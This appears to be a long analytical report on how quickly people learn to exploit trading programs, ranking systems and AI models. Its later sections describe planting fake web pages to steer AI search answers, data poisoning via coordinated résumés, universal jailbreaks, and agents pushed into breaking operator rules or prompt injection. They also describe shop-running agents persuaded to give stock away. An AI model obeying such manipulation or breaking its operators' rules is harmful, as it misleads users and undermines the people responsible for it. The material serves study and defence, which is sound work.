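The Timber Hill case can't show how fast a profit disappears once everyone can read about it, because few people seem to have known about the firm's weakness. Academic journals offer a better test, because finance researchers have published many return predictors in them. These are facts about companies or their shares, such as a share's performance over the past year, that have helped to forecast which shares would do best.

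McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tested 97 published predictors of stock returns. For each predictor, they formed a portfolio that bought shares predicted to do well and bet against those predicted to do poorly. They compared the portfolio's returns during the period covered by the original study's data, between the end of that data and publication, and after publication. Compared with the original period, returns were 26% lower before publication and 58% lower afterwards. A predictor that earned 1% a month in the original study would have earned 0.74% between the end of the data and publication, and 0.42% after publication.

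The gap matters because returns in a published study are partly luck. Researchers try many predictors and tend to publish those that did well in their data, and this luck doesn't carry over to new data. Few traders know about a predictor before publication, but some may learn of it early, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% fall as the most that luck could explain. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to people who read the research and traded on it, which moved prices and reduced the profit.

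Two further results support this explanation. Returns fell more after publication for predictors that had looked most profitable, which would have attracted the most traders. Returns also fell less for shares that were risky or hard to trade, where exploiting a predictor is less attractive. Still, McLean and Pontiff observed returns, not what traders had read, so the role of learning is an inference.

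An earlier draft of the same paper (McLean and Pontiff, 2013) used 82 predictors and found declines of about 10% before publication and 35% after it, though the 10% decline could have been zero. The share the paper attributed to luck more than doubled between this draft and the later version. The difference between the two declines, which is the paper's measure of learning, changed less, from 25 percentage points to 32.

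A later paper, *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, examined why some predictors fade more than others, using each one's Sharpe ratio, the return earned per unit of risk. The year of publication alone explained 30% of the variation in how far this ratio fell, and the fall was 5 percentage points larger for each later year of publication. Traders may have become quicker to use new research, but researchers may also have searched harder through the same data and found more flukes. The other important factors all pointed to flukes. Flukes may explain much of the difference between predictors, but not why the average predictor lost more of its return once it was published.

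The average predictor still kept about two-fifths of its original return after publication. Such patterns can therefore survive for years after they are published, partly because trading on them costs money and is risky. They are also not strictly exploits, because they can work without any program failing. And the 97 predictors include only patterns that lasted long enough for academics to find them, so any that a hedge fund discovered and traded away within a month would be missing.

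### Twelve seconds on Ethereum

A much larger case involved bots that trade cryptocurrency on Ethereum, a public ledger of transactions. Every 12 seconds, one of many computers called validators gets to add a new block of transactions to the ledger. Some of the bots, called sandwich bots, follow a predictable strategy. They watch for people who are about to buy a coin, buy it just before them, which pushes up the price, and sell it at a profit just afterwards.

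Most validators used MEV-Boost, software that lets them sell their block space to specialised builders, who fill it with transactions the validator can't see at first. An intermediary called a relay revealed the transactions once the validator had signed for the block. According to the *Post mortem* by Flashbots, which maintained the relay software, the relay didn't check that what the validator had signed was valid. A validator could therefore sign something invalid, see the bots' trades and still have time to propose a different block.

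US prosecutors accused two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of using this flaw in April 2023 to take about $25 million. Flashbots put the loss at about $20 million. CoinDesk (2024) reported that, according to the indictment, the brothers set up 16 validators, picked three traders who ran bots, and used bait transactions to learn how those bots behaved. They then lured the bots into ordering coins that few people wanted. When one of their validators had its turn, they rearranged the block to sell those coins to the bots, which could not resell them.

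The widely quoted 12 seconds is the length of a validator's turn, as DL News explains, so it is a poor measure of how fast anyone learned to do this. The US Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* describes several months of planning, and *The Great MEV Heist* (2024), which goes through the indictment, dates the start of the scheme to December 2022. MEV-Boost came into general use in September 2022, when Ethereum switched to validators, so somebody found and used the flaw within about six and a half months.

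Flashbots recorded the rest to the minute:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March | The attacker registers a validator |
| 2 April, 23:29 | The attacker asks the relay for a block, and the bots lose their money |
| 3 April, 06:11 | Somebody posts about the loss on Twitter |
| 06:41 | The relay's operators alert Flashbots |
| 07:47 | The operators switch off the relay |
| 08:28 | An outsider explains in full how the attack worked |
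| 10:06 | Flashbots releases a patch |

The patch was ready less than four hours after the first public notice, but further repairs had side effects. That evening, the teams found a related weakness and began to withhold a block's contents from validators that requested them more than two seconds into their turn. Some honest validators then missed their turns, so relays extended the limit to three seconds. Konstantopoulos and Neuder (2023) count five patches in the days after the attack and report that these patches contributed to brief network instability on 6 April.

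On 21 April, somebody who claimed responsibility for the attack emailed the developers about another method of attack. Miller says in *Disclosure* that the relay's logs showed nobody had used it.

Defense lawyers argued that the brothers' trading strategy was legitimate. The trial ended in November 2025 with a hung jury, and prosecutors asked for a retrial. Judge Jessica Clarke instead acquitted both men on 16 November 2026, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. The charges required deception, and Clarke found no evidence that the brothers had made a material misrepresentation. She also noted that they had not traded on a regulated market with rules against what they did. She did not decide whether their conduct was moral or broke some other law.

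### Why traders keep exploits secret

The more people use an exploit against a trading program, the less each of them makes from it. Suppose a firm repairs its program after losing 400,000 kroner, about what Larsen and Veiby made. Two traders who keep the exploit secret can make 200,000 each, but if a hundred people share it, they average 4,000. The players who beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot didn't have this reason to keep their methods secret, because another team's win took nothing away from them.

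Profit also gives people a reason to search for flaws and to avoid reporting them. Flashbots had bug bounty programmes for both MEV-Boost and the relay software, but anyone who finds a flaw can weigh the bounty against what the exploit would earn, in this case about $20 million. The risk of prosecution makes reporting more attractive. Each brother faced up to 20 years in prison on each count and waited two and a half years for the acquittal.

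An exploit is hard to keep secret once it is in use, because trades leave traces. The experts in the Norwegian case thought that a rational trader who saw the pattern repeat would understand it. Judge Webster thought it would take a trained observer, partly because outsiders couldn't tell that one person was behind all the trades. On Ethereum, where the ledger is public, an outsider worked out the whole attack in nine hours.

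These differences in visibility may explain why the two exploits followed such different patterns. In Oslo, taking a little at a time worked well because small losses could go unnoticed for months. On Ethereum, anyone planning to use the flaw had to expect it to work only once, so it made sense to prepare for a long time and take a large sum at once. A quick repair could then protect only against later attackers. Flashbots released its patch more than ten hours after the bots' owners lost their money.

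## How fast do people learn to game recommendation and ranking systems?

A false web page can change an AI search tool's answers within a day, and in one case did so within an hour. Publishers and political parties adapted more slowly when Facebook changed its news feed in 2018, and the first clear evidence that they had adapted appeared about nine months later. Competitors can see and copy a trick that gets a page to the top of a ranking, whereas a trader can hide an exploit for a while.

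Ranking systems can't measure quality directly, so they use signals that tend to accompany it, such as clicks, watch time, reviews and links from other sites. When a high rank is worth money, people start producing the signal without the quality. For example, a restaurant can buy five-star reviews instead of improving its food.

Google's search engine treated a link to a page as a vote for it, so site owners began buying and selling links. In 2002 Google lowered the score of SearchKing, a company that brokered links on highly ranked sites. The trade continued, but Google did not release Penguin, a general update against link schemes, until April 2012.

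### Who finds gaming worth the cost

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models gaming as two moves. An organisation publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and each person then decides whether it is worth changing the features the rule measures. In the paper's example, a school favours children from homes with many books because such children tend to do well. Parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread books.

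Suppose the school wants families with at least 100 books, a book costs $5, and every family values a place at $200. A family with b books can reach the threshold for 5 × (100 − b) dollars, which is worth paying if

5 × (100 − b) < 200, or b > 60.

Every family with 61 books or more therefore gets in. The school can anticipate this and raise the threshold to 139. A family with 100 books then buys 39 more for $195, while a family with 99 would have to spend the full $200 and doesn't. The school admits exactly the families it wanted, but many of them had to buy books just to get in.

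The higher threshold works only if all families face the same costs and benefits. A family that values a place at $400 needs only 60 books, while a family that values it at $100, perhaps because money is tight, needs 120. The school would then reject some families with 100 books and accept others with 60.

Anticipating people's responses can still help a lot. In *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), which repeated an experiment by Hardt and colleagues, an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 81% to about 54% once people could change their features. Guessing would have scored 50%. A classifier that correctly anticipated the changes scored about 80%.

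The model assumes that people know the rule from the start, so it can't show how fast they learn it. Real organisations often keep their rules secret, but Hardt and colleagues don't consider this a robust defence, since rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from who gets accepted.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Facebook began changing its news feed on 11 January 2018 to favour posts from friends and family, according to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed 'More Meaningful'* (2018). Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to describe how the company scored "meaningful social interactions". A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five, and a substantial comment 30, before adjustments for how well people knew each other. Before those adjustments, a post with 200 likes scored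 200, while one with 20 likes and ten substantial, angry comments scored 320.

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook executive to complain that divisive posts were doing best and that BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to make bad content. By April 2019, Facebook's researchers had heard similar complaints from political parties in several countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative because of Facebook's ranking change.

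People told Facebook about the problem on these dates, so the adaptation must have started earlier. The parties' own accounts are fairly good evidence of why they changed, but outside data are less clear. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study in which total shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, but the researchers had difficulty establishing the cause.

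Facebook responded slowly even though its own staff had diagnosed the problem. In spring 2020 it reduced the weight of predicted comments and reshares for posts about health and civic matters. Mark Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change more widely if it reduced engagement. The company announced broader tests for political content only in August 2021, nearly three years after Peretti's email. Engineers could have made the change much sooner, but Facebook cared about a decline in comments that the scoring system had slowed, and angry comments counted towards the total too.

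### How few people can shift a learned system

Peretti and the Polish party each responded to a rule that Facebook had set. If a system learns its rule from users' data, a group of users can change the rule itself. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues tested how large the group has to be, using a language model that identified freelancers' skills from their résumés.

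The experimenters altered some of the 25,000 résumés used for training, as if their owners had agreed to cooperate. They inserted a small, otherwise unused dash after every 20 words and labelled each of these résumés with the same skill. The trained model then assigned that skill to other résumés containing the dash. Altering fewer than 125 résumés, under 0.5% of the total, was enough to produce this result consistently.

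So few people are enough because the rest of the data contain almost no evidence about the dash. Suppose five ordinary résumés contain it and 100 people add it to theirs along with the label "web developer". At least 100 of the 105 résumés with the dash then have that label, so a model that learns the pattern accurately will treat the dash as a sign of a web developer. Training the model for longer made it easier to manipulate, as this reasoning would suggest.

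But freelancers may not control their labels. When the group could change only the text, it needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill, or 1–5% of all the data. Even then, it could not reliably make that skill the model's first choice. The experiment also assumed that the platform wouldn't notice the dashes, which it could easily delete.

People also need a reason to join the group. Suppose taking part costs $2 a day and outsiders get half the benefit that members get. Joining is then worthwhile only if the group can already deliver more than $4 a day to each member, because half of that benefit must exceed the $2 cost. A small group may never reach that threshold, even if a large one could easily sustain itself.

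### Drivers against pay algorithms

Ride-hailing drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were able to coordinate because they waited in the same car park. WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* described 120 to 150 drivers who switched off their apps together several times a night. The apps registered a shortage and raised fares, and the drivers switched back on a minute or two later. In *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019), one driver said the increase was usually $10 or $12, and sometimes $19.

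The idea predates WJLA's May 2019 report. Lior Zalmanson, a researcher at the University of Haifa, told Youn that his team had seen drivers in 2016 and 2017 try to create shortages by avoiding certain areas. Within a month of WJLA's first report, BGR (2019) repeated the station's finding that drivers were manipulating surge prices all over the country. The apparent spread may be due as much to more reporting as to more drivers copying the tactic. Lyft warned that it could remove drivers who did it, and Uber said that the practice wasn't widespread and that it had technical safeguards. Neither company published figures showing whether these measures worked.

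In 2019, couriers for the delivery service DoorDash began an online campaign called #DeclineNow, in which they refused orders below a minimum payment. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) explains that DoorDash offers a declined order to other drivers for slightly more money. VICE's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* reported that the campaign's Facebook group had over 26,000 members, who said their average pay per order had risen significantly.

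When drivers decline low offers to push up the pay, a single driver who accepts one stops the increase. Suppose an order starts at $4, gains 50 cents each time a driver declines it, and must reach $7, so six drivers in a row have to decline. If 90% of drivers take part and the rest accept any offer, the chance that all six decline is 0.9^6, or about 53%. If half take part, the chance is under 2%. Sigg and colleagues found in their model that the tactic becomes less effective as the surplus of workers grows, so a platform can resist it by signing up more drivers, without changing its algorithm.

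### What AI search tools recommend

AI search tools look up web pages and write an answer from them, so changing the pages can change the answer. This matters to many businesses. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, 2026) found that Google put an AI-written overview above its search results for 51.5% of a representative set of real queries.

In the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), reporter Thomas Germain describes publishing a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and its AI Overviews were repeating the claim. The page took 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), which adds that Anthropic's Claude wasn't fooled. But almost nobody had ever searched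 for the topic, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out, so Germain's page had little competition.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, a conference paper from Fudan University. They posted articles about an opinion, an invented concept and an invented product on sites that AI search tools often cite, then asked ten tools the same questions every day for a week.

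| Topic | Tools that cited the articles | Later answers citing them | Later answers repeating their distinctive details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The last two columns include only tools that cited an article, and count each tool's answers from the day it first did so. Over all 1,004 answers in the week, 17.5% cited the articles and 7.5% repeated their details. The BBC's result is therefore realistic for a topic nobody else has written about, but it overstates how easily someone could change an answer about a widely covered subject.

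Where the articles appeared mattered more than how many there were. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues published 40 posts on their own WordPress site and got no citations in a week. Germain needed only one page on his own site, perhaps because the site was better known or because no other page answered the question.

Companies now sell this kind of influence as generative engine optimisation, or GEO. Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. They paid at 18:16, and by 18:44 the vendor had published 13 posts. At 19:44 Doubao, an assistant made by ByteDance, cited one of them and repeated its invented details. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often the process works. In their main experiment, Doubao continued to cite the articles for at least four days after Liu and colleagues deleted them.

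Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, traced a Chinese GEO network to 1,985 accounts and about 466,000 articles that they classified as paid promotion. On the network's main accounts on Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles, the share of promotional articles that recommended or ranked products rose from 16% in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese assistants were adding web search. Most of this increase came from new accounts, while accounts active in both years hardly changed, so the network seems to have adapted largely by replacing its accounts.

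In March 2026 a national television programme in China showed a GEO service getting AI assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. The share of the network's promotional articles on Bilibili with an explicit ranking in the title fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question became more common. The accounts promoting one bicycle brand made this switch almost completely in the first days of September, around the time of a bulletin from China's internet regulator. Some of their new articles warned readers that rankings were misleading and then explained the brand's "real" position. Tang and colleagues can't tell whether the network was evading enforcement or its clients had started asking for something different.

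It is also unclear how much the clients got for their money. Between 4.5% and 20% of the pages that nine assistants cited came from the network, depending on how strictly Tang and colleagues attributed pages to it. The assistants' answers named the network's clients 52% of the time and leading brands 68% of the time. But clients that published more were no more likely to appear, and some had genuine coverage elsewhere.

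Controlled tests give better evidence that wording can change a recommendation. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reports that Nestaas and colleagues raised the rate at which AI systems recommended a fictitious camera from 34% to 59%, though those systems have since changed. *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting sellers' pages could raise the rate at which an AI agent recommended flawed products by up to 83 percentage points. That test gave the pages directly to the model, so it didn't measure how hard it would be to get the model to retrieve them.

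Google updated its spam policies to cover AI answers in May 2026, about three months after the BBC's test, according to *Google AI Spam Policy* (Corbeels, 2026), although it may already have been planning the change. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites Cornell Tech research on why it is difficult to stop manipulation at its source. Google may also have changed its system. Ray (2026) argues in *Why Calling Yourself The Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* that Google now appears to separate the pages it cites from the companies it recommends, so a firm that publishes a list ranking itself first might be helping the rivals it ranked lower.

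### Gaming and legitimate adaptation

If a school counts the books in a child's home, a parent who buys 39 books and reads them to the child has done what the school hoped for, while a parent who leaves them in the attic has gamed the rule. The count is the same in both cases. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues define gaming as gaining an unintended advantage by methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules, so their definition also depends on what the system's owner intended.

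Some researchers reject that standard when the owner is a powerful platform. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", because workers and platforms have different aims and workers may legitimately pursue their own. One person's data hardly affect a large system, but people can influence it by coordinating. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) present such coordination as a complement to regulation and to companies' own design choices. Some users also coordinate to benefit others, for instance by sharing screenshots of harmful posts so that the originals don't gain popularity.

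The main problem with this defence is that anyone can use the same methods. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are technically related to data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a system's training data. A better test is who is harmed. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes a strategy in which listeners coordinate their playlists to promote lesser-known artists, and reports that it left other users' recommendations largely unchanged. The GEO network, by contrast, promotes products such as liver tablets to people who think they are getting neutral advice.

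The two groups of drivers fall between these cases. DoorDash couriers who declined a $4 order were unwilling to do it for $4, so the algorithm was responding to accurate information. The drivers at Reagan National were available, so the shortage was false. Only the Reagan National tactic is an exploit in the narrow sense, and passengers paid higher fares because of it. Drive United, a drivers' group, defended it, saying that pay had fallen for years and that drivers were working together within the companies' terms to cover basic needs.

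## How long do chatbots and AI agents hold out against people trying to misuse them?

Experts needed about six hours to get past one leading chatbot's safeguards in 2026, while testers spent thousands of hours on another without finding a comparable method. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that keep an AI model from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is a way past them, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. AI agents that ran small shops in 2025 were easier to beat, and office workers with no special training talked them into selling at a loss.

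### The newest models

The six-hour figure comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the Institute's researchers developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI gave them. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the Institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

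Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, did better. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company's staff, the US and UK governments and private firms tested the model for thousands of hours before launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that somebody claimed to have jailbroken the model within days of its release, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

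Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of the report and imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it withdrew the model from everyone three days after its launch.

The jailbreak was narrow. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker public models could find the same flaws and produce the same code. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Access returned on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), so the repair and the government's approval together took 19 days. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the jailbreak, although the government did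 lift the controls.

In July 2026, FAR.AI, the institute that led the research on attacking KataGo, compared four models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures the cost of reliably jailbreaking each model into helping with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. The testers couldn't reliably jailbreak Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, though they might have with more effort. But somebody looking for dangerous help can choose the least protected model that knows enough, so the $300 figure may matter more than the thousands of hours spent on Fable 5.

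Developers and testing companies now often report success rates per attempt instead of hours. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a stricter test, in which a model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of n attempts. If attempts were independent, a model that refused 91.5% of the time would get through eight of them with probability

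0.915^8 ≈ 0.49, or 49%.

At 59%, the chance would be 1.5%. So a moderate improvement per attempt makes a large difference to someone who gives up after eight tries, but not to someone willing to make a hundred.

The system card's jailbreak tests leave out the separate filters that OpenAI uses in its products, so real users should find the model harder to jailbreak. The fixed part of the tests also used prompts designed to beat earlier OpenAI models, which makes those models look easier to jailbreak than they are in ordinary use.

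Gray Swan, a company that organises public jailbreaking contests, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has results for models from November 2026. The chance that one attempt would get help with chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. By the waiting-time formula, half of attackers would succeed within about 49 attempts against Astra and 12 against Gemini. Real attackers could be faster, because they can repeat whatever works instead of drawing from the whole mixture of attacks. But one harmful answer is much less useful than a universal jailbreak.

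### Ten minutes and seven hours

By the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, the AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The report compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first to answer requests about biological misuse and over seven hours to get the second to do so, a roughly 40-fold increase. The jailbreaks had success rates of 98% on the first model and 89% on the second.

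The expert took ten minutes to look up and exploit a publicly known weakness in the first model, and seven hours to develop a new attack on the second. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented the difference as a 40-fold increase in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, but the expert didn't have to discover a new one for the first model.

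The comparison is therefore between the time taken to reuse a known weakness and the time taken to discover a new one. If the person who first found the public weakness had needed three hours, discovery time would have slightly more than doubled, from three hours to seven. Reuse time might not have risen at all, since anyone who obtained the seven-hour jailbreak before the company fixed it could perhaps have applied it in ten minutes too.

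The increase still matters, because a company that blocks every publicly known jailbreak forces attackers to find their own, which few people can do. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours. But the protection lasts only if new jailbreaks stay secret or the company fixes them quickly.

The other problem is that one search on each of two models says little about the average. Suppose both times had come from searches for something new, with a constant chance of success in each. For two equally strong models, the chance that one search would take at least r times as long as the other is

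2/(1 + r).

At r = 40, this is about 5%, so luck alone probably wouldn't produce such a large gap. The same reasoning gives a 90% range of about 2 to 800 for the true ratio. The second model was very likely harder to break, but two tests are too few to tell whether it was twice as hard or hundreds of times as hard.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that would separate discovery from reuse. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. In the fuller version that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return, a jailbreak gets the top score for ease of obtaining if it is already public, and zero if it needs months of specialist work or a trusted researcher keeps it confidential. The two jailbreaks in the Institute's comparison would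 differ mainly on this measure, although both gave an expert much the same result.

### Requests, companies and access

The time needed also varies widely among models available at the same time, and even within one model. The table combines the Institute's report with figures from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies (2025). Davies leads the Institute's red team, which attacks AI systems with their owners' consent.

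| Comparison | Faster | Slower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Same model, other harmful requests and biological ones | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Open-weight model and well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |
| Recent models from two companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

The five-hour figure appears three times and may come from a single well-defended model. Even so, if two companies' models can differ tenfold at the same time, as in the last row, much of the 40-fold difference over six months in the first row could reflect which two models the Institute chose to compare.

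Biological requests are harder to get through because companies have chosen to defend against them, often by adding a separate program that looks only for this kind of misuse. The Institute also suggests that subjects with few harmless uses are easier to protect. Blocking detailed questions about making a pathogen inconveniences few people, while blocking questions about software flaws inconveniences many programmers. Anthropic accepted that inconvenience with Fable 5 and set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. A mail provider makes the same choice when it decides how much legitimate mail to lose to stop more spam.

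Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Users can then cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests and switch off any filters around it. The developer can't fix copies people already have, so an exploit may work for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

More capable models were not much different from less capable ones in how often they were fooled. AI Security Institute researchers compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public contest succeeded against them, and found only a weak relationship. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for under 10% of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.097).

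Davies concluded that companies' spending on safeguards mattered much more than how capable their models were. The data show the weak link with capability more directly than the effect of spending, which the Institute did not measure in the same way. But they are evidence against the idea that safeguards will improve automatically as models do. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can interpret inputs that a weaker program monitoring it can't.

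Davies also noted that whenever defences improved, his team developed more sophisticated attacks. Seven hours of the team's work in 2025 may therefore reflect more skill than seven hours a year earlier. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The six hours spent on GPT-5.5 don't show that safeguards had weakened since the seven-hour test, because the attackers had another year's experience and were seeking help with hacking rather than biology.

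### What happens when hundreds of people try

Public contests test chatbots against larger and more varied groups of attackers. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude protected by its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check both users' messages and the model's answers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation of these filters cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in the company's own tests. In an earlier trial of a prototype, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months without finding a universal jailbreak. That prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic made the filters less strict before the public test.

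The test ran for a week and had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons that the model was supposed to refuse. By Anthropic's account, 339 people took part, sent over 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total. The system held out for about five days. Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000.

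The results again depend heavily on whether time is measured in calendar days or hours of effort. The classifiers lasted less than a week, but people spent thousands of hours attacking them, while the Institute's experts broke a different model in seven hours. Many of the public participants had little chance of succeeding, so their hours aren't comparable with the experts' hours. The average of 11 hours per person also obscures how uneven the results were, since about 1 in 85 people passed every level.

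A much larger contest targeted AI agents, which can act for a user by, for example, sending messages or making purchases. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Over about a month, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their operators' rules, and more than 60,000 of these attempts succeeded. The success rate per attempt was

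60,000/1,800,000 ≈ 0.033, or about 3%.

The 3% is the share of attempts that succeeded, not the share of people who could misuse an agent. One person might have failed 200 times and then succeeded 50 times with the same trick, which would count as 250 attempts at a 20% success rate. Someone else might have tried ten times and given up. The participants were also competing for prizes, so 3% isn't the chance that an ordinary customer's message will cause trouble.

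Someone who keeps trying can have a much higher chance of success than 3%. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of working, 97% of people would succeed within 100 attempts. Similarly, Zou and colleagues found that nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. Many attacks that worked on one model also worked on others.

The AI Security Institute, which helped run the contest, wrote that it had identified 62,000 vulnerabilities, but that figure counts successful attacks rather than separate weaknesses, and many of the attacks probably used the same few ideas. A company might be able to block thousands of them with one repair, or it might find that a single weakness allows endless variations, as happened with cyclic attacks in Go.

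Newer models do better in comparable tests by their developers. Agents are especially exposed to prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains instructions meant to redirect an agent that reads it. OpenAI reports that the failure rate in its automated prompt injection tests fell from 3.77% to 0.21% with GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, an agent that met 1,000 such attacks a day would still fail about twice a day. OpenAI also trained the model against the same kind of automated attacker that it used in the test, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model would handle other kinds of attack. KataGo did very well against adversaries it had trained on and then lost to new ones.

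### Easy and hard tasks

A ten-day contest in September 2025 gives a better idea of how success varies from person to person. In *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) analysed records of 504 people or teams who registered to attack AI systems in 11 invented scenarios. Of these, 217 solved at least one task. Almost all of those solved the easiest, but only about a third solved the hardest, which had several layers of protection.

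| Task | Solved it | Share of the 217 | Share of all 504 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 213 | 98% | 42% |
| Hardest | 74 | 34% | 15% |

The 98% is less alarming than it sounds because Bozdemir and colleagues counted people as active only if they had solved something. The easiest task was therefore bound to have a very high success rate in this group. The other 287 people either failed at everything they tried or never started. The true success rate among people who attempted the easiest task must lie between the two columns.

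The hardest task separated the players by skill more clearly. Of the 217 players, 170 tried it and 74 of those (44%) solved it. Among the 93 players who solved fewer than ten tasks overall, 46 tried the hardest task and only one solved it. Having more people search therefore helped mainly because a larger group included more experts, not because everyone had the same small chance of success.

Half of the people who solved any task solved their first within about 19 minutes of starting one. Measured from the opening of the contest, the median was 13.6 hours, because many people signed in late. Both figures exclude people who never solved anything, so they make the AI systems look easier to beat than they were. The organisers also built the tasks to be solvable, whereas a company tries to make its safeguards impossible to pass.

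### AI-run shops

Most attempts to misuse an ordinary product are less determined than those in these contests, and some are barely hostile. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, an experiment called Project Vend. The agent started with about $1,000, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the office's messaging system.

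Staff soon talked the agent into giving them discount codes, and it let some of them apply the codes to prices it had already quoted. It gave away other items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned offering a staff discount when almost all the customers were staff, the agent announced that it would end the discounts, but it started offering them again within days. By the end of the month, the shop's net worth had fallen below $800. Not all of the loss was due to exploitation. The steepest fall came when the agent bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

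The Wall Street Journal tried a similar shop in its newsroom in late 2025. The agent resisted while only a few people could message it, but the paper then opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. One of them exchanged more than 140 messages with the agent before it agreed to give everything away for two hours, and another soon got it to drop all its prices to zero. Within days, it had given away almost all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that staff had persuaded it to buy, and had lost hundreds of dollars.

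The shared channel helped the exploit spread. Everyone could see what the agent had agreed to, so a colleague who wanted free snacks didn't have to repeat the 140 messages. With most chatbots, each conversation is private, so a person has to publish a trick before others can copy it.

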